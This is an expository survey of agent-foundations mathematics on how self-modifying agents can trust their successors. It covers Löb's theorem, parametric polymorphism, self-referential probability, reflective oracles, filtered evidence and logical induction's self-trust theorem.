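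Any sound form of trust has to rule this out, so something must decrease with each step back towards a prover that proved the theorem directly. On the ladder of theories, the strength of the axioms decreases. Under Weaver's rule, the number on the screen decreases. A prover that copies X from a screen showing 1,584 must display at least 1,585, so anyone who follows the numbers back will eventually find a direct proof. All the provers can use PA, but the rule alone does not let A approve a successor, because A doesn't know in advance what number B will reach. If designers cap B's number, A needs a higher cap than B, so the caps fall from one generation to the next.

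One reader pointed out that a line of mathematicians who each trust their advisor raises no difficulty if the line has a first member. The first mathematician proves theorems in PA, and each later one has an extra axiom that the previous one is right, which makes each theory stronger than the one before. But a program that builds successors has to trust the programs that come after it, so it needs the strongest theory at the start.

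Fallenstein thinks Yudkowsky might object that infinite lines of advisors are a problem only in infinite worlds, and replies that one can reason about infinite worlds in PA. Suppose PA* is PA plus, for every sentence X, the axiom that X is true if PA* proves it. If the mathematicians used PA* as their theory, their reasoning could be turned into a formal proof in PA* that 0 = 1. A theory that permits endless deferral is therefore inconsistent even if the actual world is finite.

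### Trust for κ more steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a partial escape called parametric polymorphism, in which every program keeps the same theory and a number mentioned in the theory decreases instead. In a simple version, T is PA with an extra symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number that may be zero. For every claim φ(κ), whether or not it mentions κ, T has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

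T is consistent, even though its axioms refer to what T proves. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so everything T proves is true (assuming PA's axioms are). Suppose everything T proves is true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms require only that T's theorems be true when κ is n, which they are. So everything T proves is also true when κ is n + 1. By induction, everything T proves is true for every value of κ.

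Suppose A has to stop a reactor from overheating. At step t, A takes an action only if T proves that, given the action, the reactor will stay cool from step t to step t + κ. A is to hand over control to B, which uses the same theory and rule. There are two cases to consider.

- If κ is 0, A only has to prove that the reactor will stay cool during step t, while it builds B.
- If κ is greater than 0, A also needs the reactor to stay cool from step t + 1 to step t + κ. B will act at step t + 1 only if T proves that the reactor will stay cool from then until step t + 1 + κ. The axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, so the reactor will stay cool until step t + κ, as required.

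A can therefore approve B, provided A also knows that B will be able to prove some action safe, such as shutting the reactor down. B can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and so on without limit.

The drawback is that A can conclude less than B has proved. If B proves an ordinary mathematical claim X, A can conclude only that if κ > 0, then X is true. A cannot remove the condition, because everything T proves also holds when κ is 0, so T does not prove that κ > 0. If B relied on a third program's proof of X, A can conclude only that if κ > 1, then X is true. Each further program in the chain raises the number by one, so no number would be high enough for the infinite line of advisors.

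No program in the chain will discover that κ is too small and stop building successors. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* includes a correction explaining that such a program never discovers anything about κ. T cannot prove that κ is at most 5, for instance, since its theorems also hold when κ is 6. The designers also cannot just add the axiom κ > 0 to T and have each program trust others with the same axiom. T would then prove □X → X for every ordinary claim X, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

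It is also unclear why A should accept a guarantee that lasts for κ steps when κ is unspecified. The designers can reason that the guarantee holds for every value of κ, so the reactor will never overheat. A cannot reason this way within T, because it would have to prove that T is sound, so the designers have to make the argument for it when they choose its rule for action. The construction also suits an agent that accepts any action meeting a fixed standard, and an agent that looks for the best action would need something more.

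### Reasoners that make mistakes

Real reasoners are not infallible theorem provers. One reader of Fallenstein's parable objected that even a tiny chance of error in the prover would ruin both the problem and the proposed solution. A reply on the same page accepts that a real agent would have to use probabilities, and that the problem might then disappear. But deduction was well understood, while probabilistic reasoning about logical claims was not yet, and an agent would probably still use deduction to analyse another program's source code. MIRI similarly told Open Philanthropy that it worked with logical sentences because they are the simplest setting for toy models of reasoners with limited powers of deduction. This is a good reason to study the obstacle, but it does not show that real programs will face it.

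Another reader thought that trust should weaken with each link in the chain, until someone needs more certainty and checks the proof. Suppose each advisor has an independent 1% chance of passing on a falsehood. A theorem passed through 100 advisors then has about a 37% chance of arriving without error. In this proposal, confidence takes the place of the number on the screen in Weaver's rule.

Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle by itself. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, and used it to show how programs can come to rely on each other. Suppose two programs play a game in which each does better if both cooperate than if neither does. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let X be the claim that both cooperate. If there is a proof of X, both programs will find it and cooperate,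 which makes X true. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove X, and they cooperate. They don't need to have similar code. This works because the programs' own choices determine whether X is true, whereas A has no influence over whether B's lemma is true.

### What changes with probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. For such an agent, "T proves X" becomes "the program's credence in X is at least 0.9". P3 in Löb's proof was the principle that if T proves X, then T proves that T proves X. The corresponding principle would be that if the program's credence in X is at least 0.9, the program is almost certain that its credence in X is at least 0.9. This principle can fail if the program knows its own credences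 only to within some margin, however small. The program may then be almost certain only that its credence is at least 0.8999.

S is now the statement that if the program's credence in S is at least 0.9, then X is true. To prove S, the program must show that X follows from a credence of at least 0.9 in S, but it can only show that X follows from a credence of at least 0.9001. This gap stops the proof, and making the margin smaller narrows the gap but never closes it.

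The conclusion of Löb's theorem also fails. Suppose the program knows that its credences in a claim and its negation add up to about 1. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that its credence in 0 = 1 is below 0.9. It can therefore prove that if its credence in 0 = 1 is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1, because the condition is never met. If Löb's theorem carried over, the program would have to prove that 0 = 1, and it does not. The same argument does not work in PA, because PA cannot prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.

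Removing the obstacle doesn't show that an agent would approve its successors. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong gave no positive result of that kind, although they sketch some themselves. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which introduces a theory of probabilities that refer to themselves, states that the obstacle is not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a version of the theory that a program can compute and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it.

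Christiano had asked what an agent could believe about its own accuracy if it was only 99% confident of being correct. If an agent considers itself perfectly calibrated, its present credence in X, conditional on its later assigning X a credence of p, is exactly p. When p is 1, the agent is certain that whatever it is certain of is true, which may bring back the problem posed by Löb's theorem. Christiano suggested allowing the conditional credence to be anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01. He left open whether this is consistent, and whether it would be enough to make the agent keep its deduction engine running.

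A margin of 0.01 is also large for rare events. An agent might correctly give a lottery ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but within that margin it could expect such tickets to win nearly one time in a hundred. Another reader noted that errors can be correlated. An agent that overrates one piece of evidence may overrate many similar pieces and become far too confident, and a condition applied to each claim separately does not reveal this.

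### Trust as an assumption

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* accepts Löb's theorem but denies that it is a problem for trust. An agent cannot prove that its own logic is sound, but it acts on that logic's conclusions anyway. Whether those conclusions are true depends on what the symbols stand for, which the axioms cannot determine. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason correctly from the rules it has and still be wrong about the game. The essay concludes that every agent must assume its logic is sound, test this assumption against experience, and revise it when it fails. The assumption covers any proof in that logic, so A can accept B's proofs as readily as its own.

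A's reliance on its own logic, L, cannot be based on a proof in L. But a critic on the same page asks how the assumption that L is sound affects what A does. If A uses this assumption in deciding to build B, A is relying on a stronger theory, which consists of L and the assumption. If B acts only on proofs in L, it lacks the assumption and cannot approve a successor in the same way. If B has the assumption too, A needs a further assumption that the stronger theory is sound, which leads back to the ladder of theories.

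The essay's reply is that B's other beliefs don't matter, as long as B produces valid proofs in L. That is enough for A to use a lemma shown on the theorem prover's screen, but not for A to approve a successor that must make the same kind of decision about its own successors.

Designers could instead build the permission into A's rule for action. A may take any action that it proves will achieve its goal, and it may also build any program that follows this same rule. A then needs no proof that B is sound. But it can build only programs with exactly this rule, so it can never adopt a better logic. Its task may also never get done. If A has to shut the reactor down, it may build B to do it, B may build another program, and so on. The reactor would then keep running even though every program followed the rule.

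## Probabilities that refer to themselves

To reason about its own credences, an agent needs a language that can mention them. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory capable of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it isn't. However, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a language can contain a symbol for the probability that an agent gives to each of the language's sentences, as long as the agent knows these probabilities only approximately. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

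Logicians have two older responses to the liar paradox. One is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a stronger language, which leads to a hierarchy like the one Löb's theorem imposes on provers. The other is to count the liar sentence as neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors object that many harmless sentences then lose their truth values too, and that no test within the language can identify them. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* nevertheless takes the second approach for probabilities, by extending Saul Kripke's theory of truth. A problematic sentence may then have no definite probability, only a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.

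### Exact and approximate self-knowledge

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and add a symbol Pr to its language. P(X) is agent A's credence in X, and Pr(X) expresses that credence in the language. So P(Pr(X) > 0.5) is A's credence in the claim that its own credence in X is above 0.5. A's credences are coherent, and A assigns probability 1 to everything T proves.

This doesn't yet connect the symbol Pr with A's credences, P. A could be certain of X and also certain that Pr(X) is 0. The obvious way to connect them is to require exact self-knowledge, meaning that if P(X) = q, then P(Pr(X) = q) = 1.

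That is inconsistent. Let p be a rational number above 0 and at most 1, and let G be the sentence "Pr(G) < p", which can be built using the construction behind Löb's theorem. Let q be A's credence in G.

- If q is below p, A is certain that Pr(G) is below p. That is what G states, so A is certain of G and q is 1, which is not below p.
- If q is at least p, A is certain that Pr(G) is at least p. A is then certain that G is false, so q is 0, which is below p.

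The 2013 paper therefore asks for less. For every sentence X and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(X) < b, then P(a < Pr(X) < b) = 1.

If A's credence in X is 0.7, A is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and within any smaller margin around 0.7, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7. The inequalities must be strict because if the schema used "at most" instead of "less than", a and b could both be 0.7, and A would have to be certain that its credence is exactly 0.7.

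Under this schema, A's credence in G must be exactly p. If it were below p, A would be certain that Pr(G) < p, and so certain of G, which would make the credence 1. If it were above p, A would be certain that Pr(G) > p, and so certain that G is false, which would make the credence 0. A credence of exactly p leads to no contradiction, because any interval around p contains numbers on both sides, so A can be unsure on which side Pr(G) falls.

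For example, if p is 0.9, A is 90% confident that its credence in G is below 0.9 and 10% confident that it is at least 0.9. A is also certain that this credence is within a billionth of 0.9. When p is 0.5, G has the same form as the earlier sentence L about B's credences.

### Why such credences exist

The schema has to hold for every sentence at once, including sentences about each other's probabilities. To show this is possible, the paper starts with any coherent set of credences and lists every true claim of the form "a < Pr(X) < b" about it. The paper then collects all the coherent sets of credences that assign probability 1 to every claim on the list. A set of credences satisfies the schema if it belongs to the collection built from it.

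The idea is easiest to see for G alone, with p = 0.9. Let x be the guessed credence in G. If x is below 0.9, every member of the collection gives G credence 1, and if x is above 0.9, every member gives G credence 0. If x is exactly 0.9, members need only assign credence 1 to Pr(G) being extremely close to 0.9, so they can give G any credence from 0 to 1.

On a graph, these values form a line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.9 and a line at height 0. The diagonal, where the resulting credence equals the guess, crosses the drop at 0.9. Under exact self-knowledge, a guess of 0.9 would allow only a credence of 0, so the vertical drop would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

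Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to infinitely many sentences. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, each collection has at least one member, because Pr can stand for the guess. An average of two members is also a member. If a sequence of guesses converges, and members chosen from their collections also converge, the limit of those members belongs to the collection for the limiting guess. The theorem then guarantees that some set of credences belongs to its own collection.

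No program can compute the credences in the theorem. Such a program would give every sentence a credence, with 1 for everything T proves and 0 for everything T refutes. It would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible.

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* defines Pr in a way that a program can approximate. The definition starts with a search for a proof in T that the credences do not fit some finite description. If the search finds one, the credences are defined to fit that description. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof, and the credences come from a fixed point instead. They are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on each credence but can't determine how close its current guess is.

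### Why self-knowledge is not self-trust

A satisfies the schema perfectly and still fails to trust its own credence in G. With p at 0.9, A has credence 0.1 in the claim that Pr(G) is at least 0.9. If that claim is true, G is false. So

P(G | Pr(G) ≥ 0.9) = 0,

whereas Total Trust requires at least 0.9. On the supposition that Pr(G) is below 0.9, A is certain of G, although the mirror-image condition requires a credence of at most 0.9. Neither condition could fail by more.

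This affects which choices A would delegate. Suppose an agent with A's credences can have 0.9 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if G is true, and takes the ticket whenever its credence in G is at least 0.9. The ticket is worthless in exactly those cases, and the agent takes the money in all others. A therefore expects 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, from letting this agent choose, and would do better by taking the money.

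If the sum is 0.89, the problem disappears, because A is certain that its credence is above 0.89 and so expects the agent to take the ticket, which A values at 0.9. The failure depends on a perfectly sharp threshold, and logical inductors satisfy a version of the condition by making the threshold gradual.

For most sentences, the schema fails to establish trust for a simpler reason: it has nothing to do with accuracy. If A has credence 0.7 in rain, it is already certain that its credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, so conditioning on this leaves its credence at 0.7, as a version of Reflection for ranges would require. This holds whether the 0.7 came from careful forecasting or was arbitrary. Lewis's crystal-gazer could know exactly how confident she was in each of her visions even if the visions were unreliable.

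The framework also leaves out the situation in which A knows B's code but not its output. T can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, and A is certain of everything T proves, so A knows all these outputs. A can be uncertain only about statements that T neither proves nor disproves, such as those about A's own credences.

### Two further costs

A cannot be certain that its own credences satisfy the schema. Let H be the sentence "Pr(H) < 1", which is G with p set to 1. A's credence in H must be 1. Suppose A is also certain that its credences are coherent and satisfy the schema. It can then reason that if Pr(H) were below 1, it would be certain of this, and therefore of H, which would make Pr(H) equal to 1. A concludes that Pr(H) is 1 and so H is false, which contradicts its certainty of H. The 2013 paper left open whether A's credences could satisfy some weaker principle while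 A is certain that they do.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that H also leads A to strange beliefs about whole numbers. A is certain that Pr(H) is less than 1. By the schema, it is also certain that Pr(H) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. A is therefore certain that there is a whole number n for which Pr(H) is below 1 − 1/n, but for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, it is certain that n is not that number.

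Some "non-standard" interpretations of arithmetic satisfy all of this because they contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. A has to give all its credence to such interpretations and none to the ordinary whole numbers. The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases add up in the usual way. If the rule covers only finitely many cases, a measure confined to the ordinary numbers can satisfy a version of the schema. Limiting the rule in this way is a real concession for an agent reasoning about what programs eventually do.

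### Programs that consult the same oracle

The same tolerance at the threshold lets equally powerful programs predict each other. If two programs each try to simulate the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program will finish. It doesn't solve this problem, because a program with the oracle still can't in general predict another program that has it.

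Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle O that answers questions about programs that can consult O themselves. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p. M can flip coins and call O, and it always returns 0 or 1 (strictly, with probability 1). The oracle must follow these rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, O answers 0.
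- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any probabilities.

A liar program shows why the last rule is needed. Suppose M queries O about its own output at threshold 0.9 and returns the opposite of the answer. If M's probability of returning 1 were above 0.9, O would always answer 1 and M would always return 0. If it were below 0.9, O would always answer 0 and M would always return 1. So the probability must be exactly 0.9, with O answering 1 one time in ten. A had to assign 0.9 to G for much the same reason. Fallenstein and colleagues prove, again with Kakutani's theorem, that a single oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once.

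A program can use O to find another program's probabilities to any precision. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that halves the range with each question. For instance, if O answers 1 at threshold 1/2, the program next asks about 3/4. The program cannot find the exact value, because O's answers may be random when the threshold equals the probability.

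Matching Pennies shows how agents use the oracle to make decisions. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins a dollar if they match, while the second wins it if they don't. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability r. The first player's expected winnings are r from heads and 1 − r from tails. The first player writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

½ + ½ (winnings from heads − winnings from tails),

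which here equals r. It asks O about E at threshold ½ and plays heads if the answer is 1. The second player does the same with its own winnings.

If r were above ½, the first player would always play heads. The second would then always play tails, making r zero and contradicting the assumption. Similar reasoning rules out r below ½. Both players must therefore choose heads exactly half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

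A Nash equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle the players share, rather than their own reasoning, determines which one they play.

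### Learning what the other players do

In Matching Pennies the players knew each other's code. Wyeth and colleagues consider players who have to learn each other's strategies, starting from a prior over possible strategies. A player's predictions are sure to become accurate if its prior gives some positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when every player is learning. If the first player adds the second's actual strategy to its list of possibilities, its own best strategy may change. The second player must then add that new strategy to its own list, which may change its best strategy too.

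The class of programs that share a reflective oracle is large enough to stop this regress. It contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they face. In a known game repeated indefinitely, players with suitable priors over the class converge to approximate Nash equilibrium. When the game is also unknown, the result holds for players who repeatedly sample a hypothesis from their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

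Wyeth and colleagues also show that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, so a real program could approximate these players. As before, the program would have no measure of how good its approximation was at any given time.

### Foresight in place of trust

Abram Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* that reflective oracles solve the wrong problem for understanding trust. They allow a kind of "prophecy", since a program can look ahead to the results of any computation, including its own. Trusting someone is easy if you can foresee everything they will do, but that leaves the Vingean problem unsolved, and computers with such foresight don't seem feasible in our universe. Demski says much the same of Christiano's self-referring probabilities.

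If A can consult the oracle about B, A is in much the same position as a logically omniscient agent. Only B's coin flips and the oracle's random answers remain uncertain. Unless X depends on B's output or B has observed something that A has not, these are unrelated to X, so A can never expect B's estimate of X to be more accurate than its own.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead wanted a model of a perfect reasoner that is an ordinary part of its world, to make it easier to tell which difficulties of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world they reason about. Reflective oracles help with this. Programs can predict each other without contradiction when computing power is no obstacle, so the difficulty of trusting an unpredictable program must come largely from limits on computation.

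### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the oracle approach to agents that have to learn about their own behaviour. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, and on the reflective-oracle work that followed. AIXI treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world it predicts. The paper's agents instead have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with what they will observe.

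Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate, whereas at a Nash equilibrium both defect. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether one should count one's own choice as evidence in this way, and the oracle construction doesn't settle the question.

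Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to this setting and also propose an alternative oracle, which answers questions about a single predictor. This predictor averages the predictions of all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. They propose the alternative partly because a reflective oracle has to assign probabilities even to the outputs of a program that may run forever. It can split the probability of never halting arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, and the new oracle keeps these arbitrary numbers from affecting the average.

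In return, all agents using it must share the same prior, and they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The new oracle is no more computable than the old one, so Demski's objection applies to it too.

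## Trusting one's own later estimates

An agent without an oracle has to learn about another program from its past outputs. This is harder than it looks, even if the program never outputs anything false, because it may output only selected truths. Alignment Forum's *Filtered evidence* uses the term "filtered evidence" for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

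*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He must say only true things, but he can leave out some of what he knows. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones.

Suppose a buyer starts with credence 0.5 that a box contains a diamond, and the stamp appears on 80% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones. If she saw the stamp herself, her credence should rise to 2/3. But suppose the stamp is one of ten independent signs with these frequencies, and the arguer names one favourable sign whenever he can find one. He can find one on almost every box, so her credence should stay at about 0.5 when he names the stamp. She has to update on the fact that he mentioned it, which requires hypotheses about how he chooses what to mention.

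### An honest program that announces theorems

Abram Demski has argued that forming such hypotheses can be impossible for a limited Bayesian, meaning an agent with coherent credences that it updates by conditioning on what it observes. The difficulty arises even if the speaker is honest and its next announcement is easy to predict. Let A listen to B, which announces mathematical claims one at a time. Demski's argument uses four conditions:

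- A gives some positive credence to every list of claims that a program could produce, provided the program works slowly enough for A to keep up.
- A takes B to be honest. Given that B announces X at a particular time, A's credence in X is 1.
- A's credences in a claim and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute A's credences.

No Bayesian can meet all four. Suppose B lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) in some fixed order. A gives this list positive credence from the start, and as B's announcements keep matching it, that credence eventually passes 0.5. Every theorem X has a place on the list, so A is then more than 50% confident that B will announce X. Since A takes B to be honest, A's credence in X must also be above 0.5. If PA refutes X, the negation of X is on the list, so A's credence in X must be below 0.5. A program that computed A's credences could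 therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

A can easily predict B's next announcement, because it can run through the list itself and B can wait as long as necessary between announcements. The difficulty is that A's credences today have to reflect everything B will ever announce. Weakening the assumption of honesty doesn't help much. If A has credence 0.8 in whatever B announces, and its credence in the list has risen to 0.9, it still has credence of at least 0.72 in every theorem.

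Demski's readers disagreed about which condition caused the problem. One thought that honesty was irrelevant, since the problem arises as soon as A has to reason about all the outputs of an endless process. On this view, the result only shows that A can't have a perfect model of a program that isn't smaller than itself. Demski replied that each of his conditions, on its own, is compatible with A having a perfect model of B among its hypotheses. A Bayesian has already worked out everything that its hypotheses imply. Another reader attributed the problem to the combination of conditions. If believing something means acting well in light of it, A can believe that B is honest or believe an exact model of B, but not both.

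Demski accepted that researchers already working on logical uncertainty would learn little about filtered evidence from his result. For them, it was better seen as a limit on how much one particular prior over mathematical claims could be extended to learn. His point about Bayesian belief still suggests that a limited agent could keep both its trust in B and its wide range of hypotheses if its credences did not have to reflect every consequence immediately.

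### Credences as prices

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, requires credences to become coherent only in the limit, as the agent thinks forever. The credences may conflict on any given day, as long as no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the conflicts.

On each day n, the agent assigns a credence Pₙ(X) to every sentence X. This credence is also the price in dollars at which anyone may buy or sell a share in X, which is worth $1 if X is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process slowly proves theorems. For example, by day n it might have proved every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

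A trader is a strategy that specifies what to buy and sell each day, given all the prices up to and including that day's. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, it may buy gradually more of X as the price falls, but it may not suddenly start buying when the price drops below 50 cents. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has proved by that day. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

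This way of keeping accounts rewards traders for spotting logical relationships, even between sentences that are never settled. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but neither proves nor refutes either one alone. A trader that buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten shares of Y at 30 cents pays $5. Once the deductive process proves "X or Y", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

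The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and an agent that meets it is a logical inductor. Ordinary coherence is much more demanding, because it rules out every Dutch book. Anyone who knows a single theorem that the agent doesn't know can construct a Dutch book against it, so only a logically omniscient agent is coherent. A logical inductor may lose money to better-informed traders, but an efficient trader that risks only a limited amount can win only a limited amount from it.

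The criterion ensures that the credence in each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. Similar arguments show that the limiting credences are coherent.

### Believing claims before their proofs arrive

A logical inductor can learn to believe a program that offers no proofs. *Logical Induction* compares such a program to Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for stating results without rigorous proofs, and the inductor to his colleague G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. Suppose a program B efficiently produces a claim Xₙ each day, and every claim is a theorem, but the proofs get longer and longer. The inductor's credence Pₙ(Xₙ) then approaches 1, so it comes to believe B's claims as soon as they appear, perhaps centuries before the deductive process proves them.

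To see why, suppose the price of B's latest claim kept dropping below 95 cents. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, and then buy another. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than a dollar at risk.

Demski's Bayesian had to be confident of every theorem as soon as it recognised the list, but the inductor only has to be confident of B's nth claim by about day n. On any given day, it may have little credence in theorems much further down the list, even if it is confident that B is honest and will announce them. These credences are incoherent, but no efficient trader can profit from the incoherence indefinitely.

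The inductor also gains some of the trust that a prover cannot have because of Löb's theorem. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor that observes proofs in PA becomes nearly certain by day n that no PA proof of f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction. (Its credence that PA is consistent stays below 1.) An agent that assumed every theory was consistent until refuted would do as well on this test. Unlike that agent, if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to reject each one when it appears on the list, however long the shortest proof of a contradiction is.

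### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* that meets the criterion builds on a method that searches each day for prices at which a single trader can't profit. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money whichever sentences are true.

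The algorithm finds approximate versions of these prices by trying one list of rational numbers after another. It stops when the trader's gain on day n can't exceed 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the trader's total gain below a dollar.

To defend against all efficient traders, the algorithm combines them into one. It goes through a list of every efficient trader and adds the kth on day k. Each trader has one version for every whole-dollar budget, and the algorithm scales down a version's orders whenever they could lose more than remains of its budget. The version of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which keeps the combination finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, so could the combined trader. The algorithm sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

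For example, suppose one trader orders 0.6 − x shares of X at price x, selling if this is negative, and another orders 0.9 − x. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, their weighted orders cancel at a price of 0.7. So the inductor's credence is a compromise among the traders' estimates, and a trader that has lost most of its budget has little influence on it.

### The self-trust theorem

The criterion also implies that an inductor comes to trust its own later credences. The exact statement uses these symbols:

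- Xₙ is the sentence under consideration on day n. An efficient program must be able to write down the whole sequence of these sentences. In the formula, Xₙ stands for 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.
- m is a later day, given by m = f(n). The function f must take time at most polynomial in f(n) to compute, so m could be n + 1, 2ⁿ or far later.
- Pₘ(Xₙ) is the inductor's credence in Xₙ on day m.
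- pₙ is a threshold between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices up to day n.
- δₙ is a small positive number, which an efficient program must also be able to compute.
- w is a weight that depends on the later credence. It is 0 if Pₘ(Xₙ) is at most pₙ, 1 if Pₘ(Xₙ) is at least pₙ + δₙ, and (Pₘ(Xₙ) − pₙ)/δₙ in between.
- Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. For a quantity between 0 and 1, it is the average of the inductor's credences that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n.

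The theorem states that

Eₙ[Xₙ × w] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[w],

where ≳ means that if the left side is smaller than the right, the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

The weight w is a gradual measure of whether the later credence exceeds the threshold pₙ. If pₙ is 0.7 and δₙ is 0.02, a later credence of 0.71 gives a weight of 1/2. So the left side is roughly the present expectation that the sentence is true and the later credence exceeds pₙ. The right side is pₙ times the present expectation that the later credence exceeds pₙ.

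### The trader that would profit

Suppose an inductor kept violating the theorem. Let Xₙ be the claim that the ball leaves the nth box by the top chute. The blueprint determines whether Xₙ is true. The inductor thinks its later credence in Xₙ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, but it gives Xₙ only a 60% chance of being true if that later credence is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, the left side of the inequality is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is less than the right side, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

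A trader can then spend 30 cents on a contract that pays Xₙ × w dollars and collect 35 cents by selling 0.7 of a contract that pays w dollars, leaving it with 5 cents. It builds the contracts from shares in sentences such as "Xₙ × w exceeds 1/n". On day m, the trader sells w shares of Xₙ at that day's price.

- If the later credence is 0.9, then w is 1. The trader receives 90 cents for its share and owes 70 cents on the contract it sold. The share it sold cancels the contract it bought, so it no longer matters whether the ball comes out at the top.
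- If the later credence is 0.1, then w is 0, and neither contract pays anything.

The trader gains at least 5 cents in both cases. Once the deductive process confirms the price on day m, the trader can repeat this with another box. No trader can keep making these gains against an inductor forever, so any violations have to shrink to zero.

The sale on day m always covers the debt, because w is positive only when the price on that day is above the threshold. The trader has to recognise day m when it arrives, so f can't take too long to compute. The trader also uses w to decide how many shares to sell. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so w has to change gradually.

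*Logical Induction* also states a more general result, from which the self-trust theorem follows. For any quantity X between 0 and 1 and any weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m,

Eₙ[X × w] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ(X) × w].

In the self-trust theorem, the later estimate is above p whenever w is positive, so the right side is at least p × Eₙ[w], apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If w is always 1, the general result implies that the present estimate equals the expected later estimate, as Reflection requires. If w is positive only when the later estimate is in a narrow band around p, the general result becomes a softened version of Reflection itself.

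### A softened form of Total Trust

In his slides on *Logical Induction*, Andrew Critch roughly interprets the self-trust theorem as the claim that an inductor's present credence, conditional on its later credence being at least p, is also at least p. This is the Total Trust condition with the inductor's later self as B.

Take the Total Trust inequality, E[X | B(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, and let s be 1 if B(X) is at least t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying both sides by the probability that B(X) is at least t gives

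E[X × s] ≥ t × E[s].

Replacing the abrupt s with the gradual w, and ≥ with ≳, turns this into the self-trust theorem.

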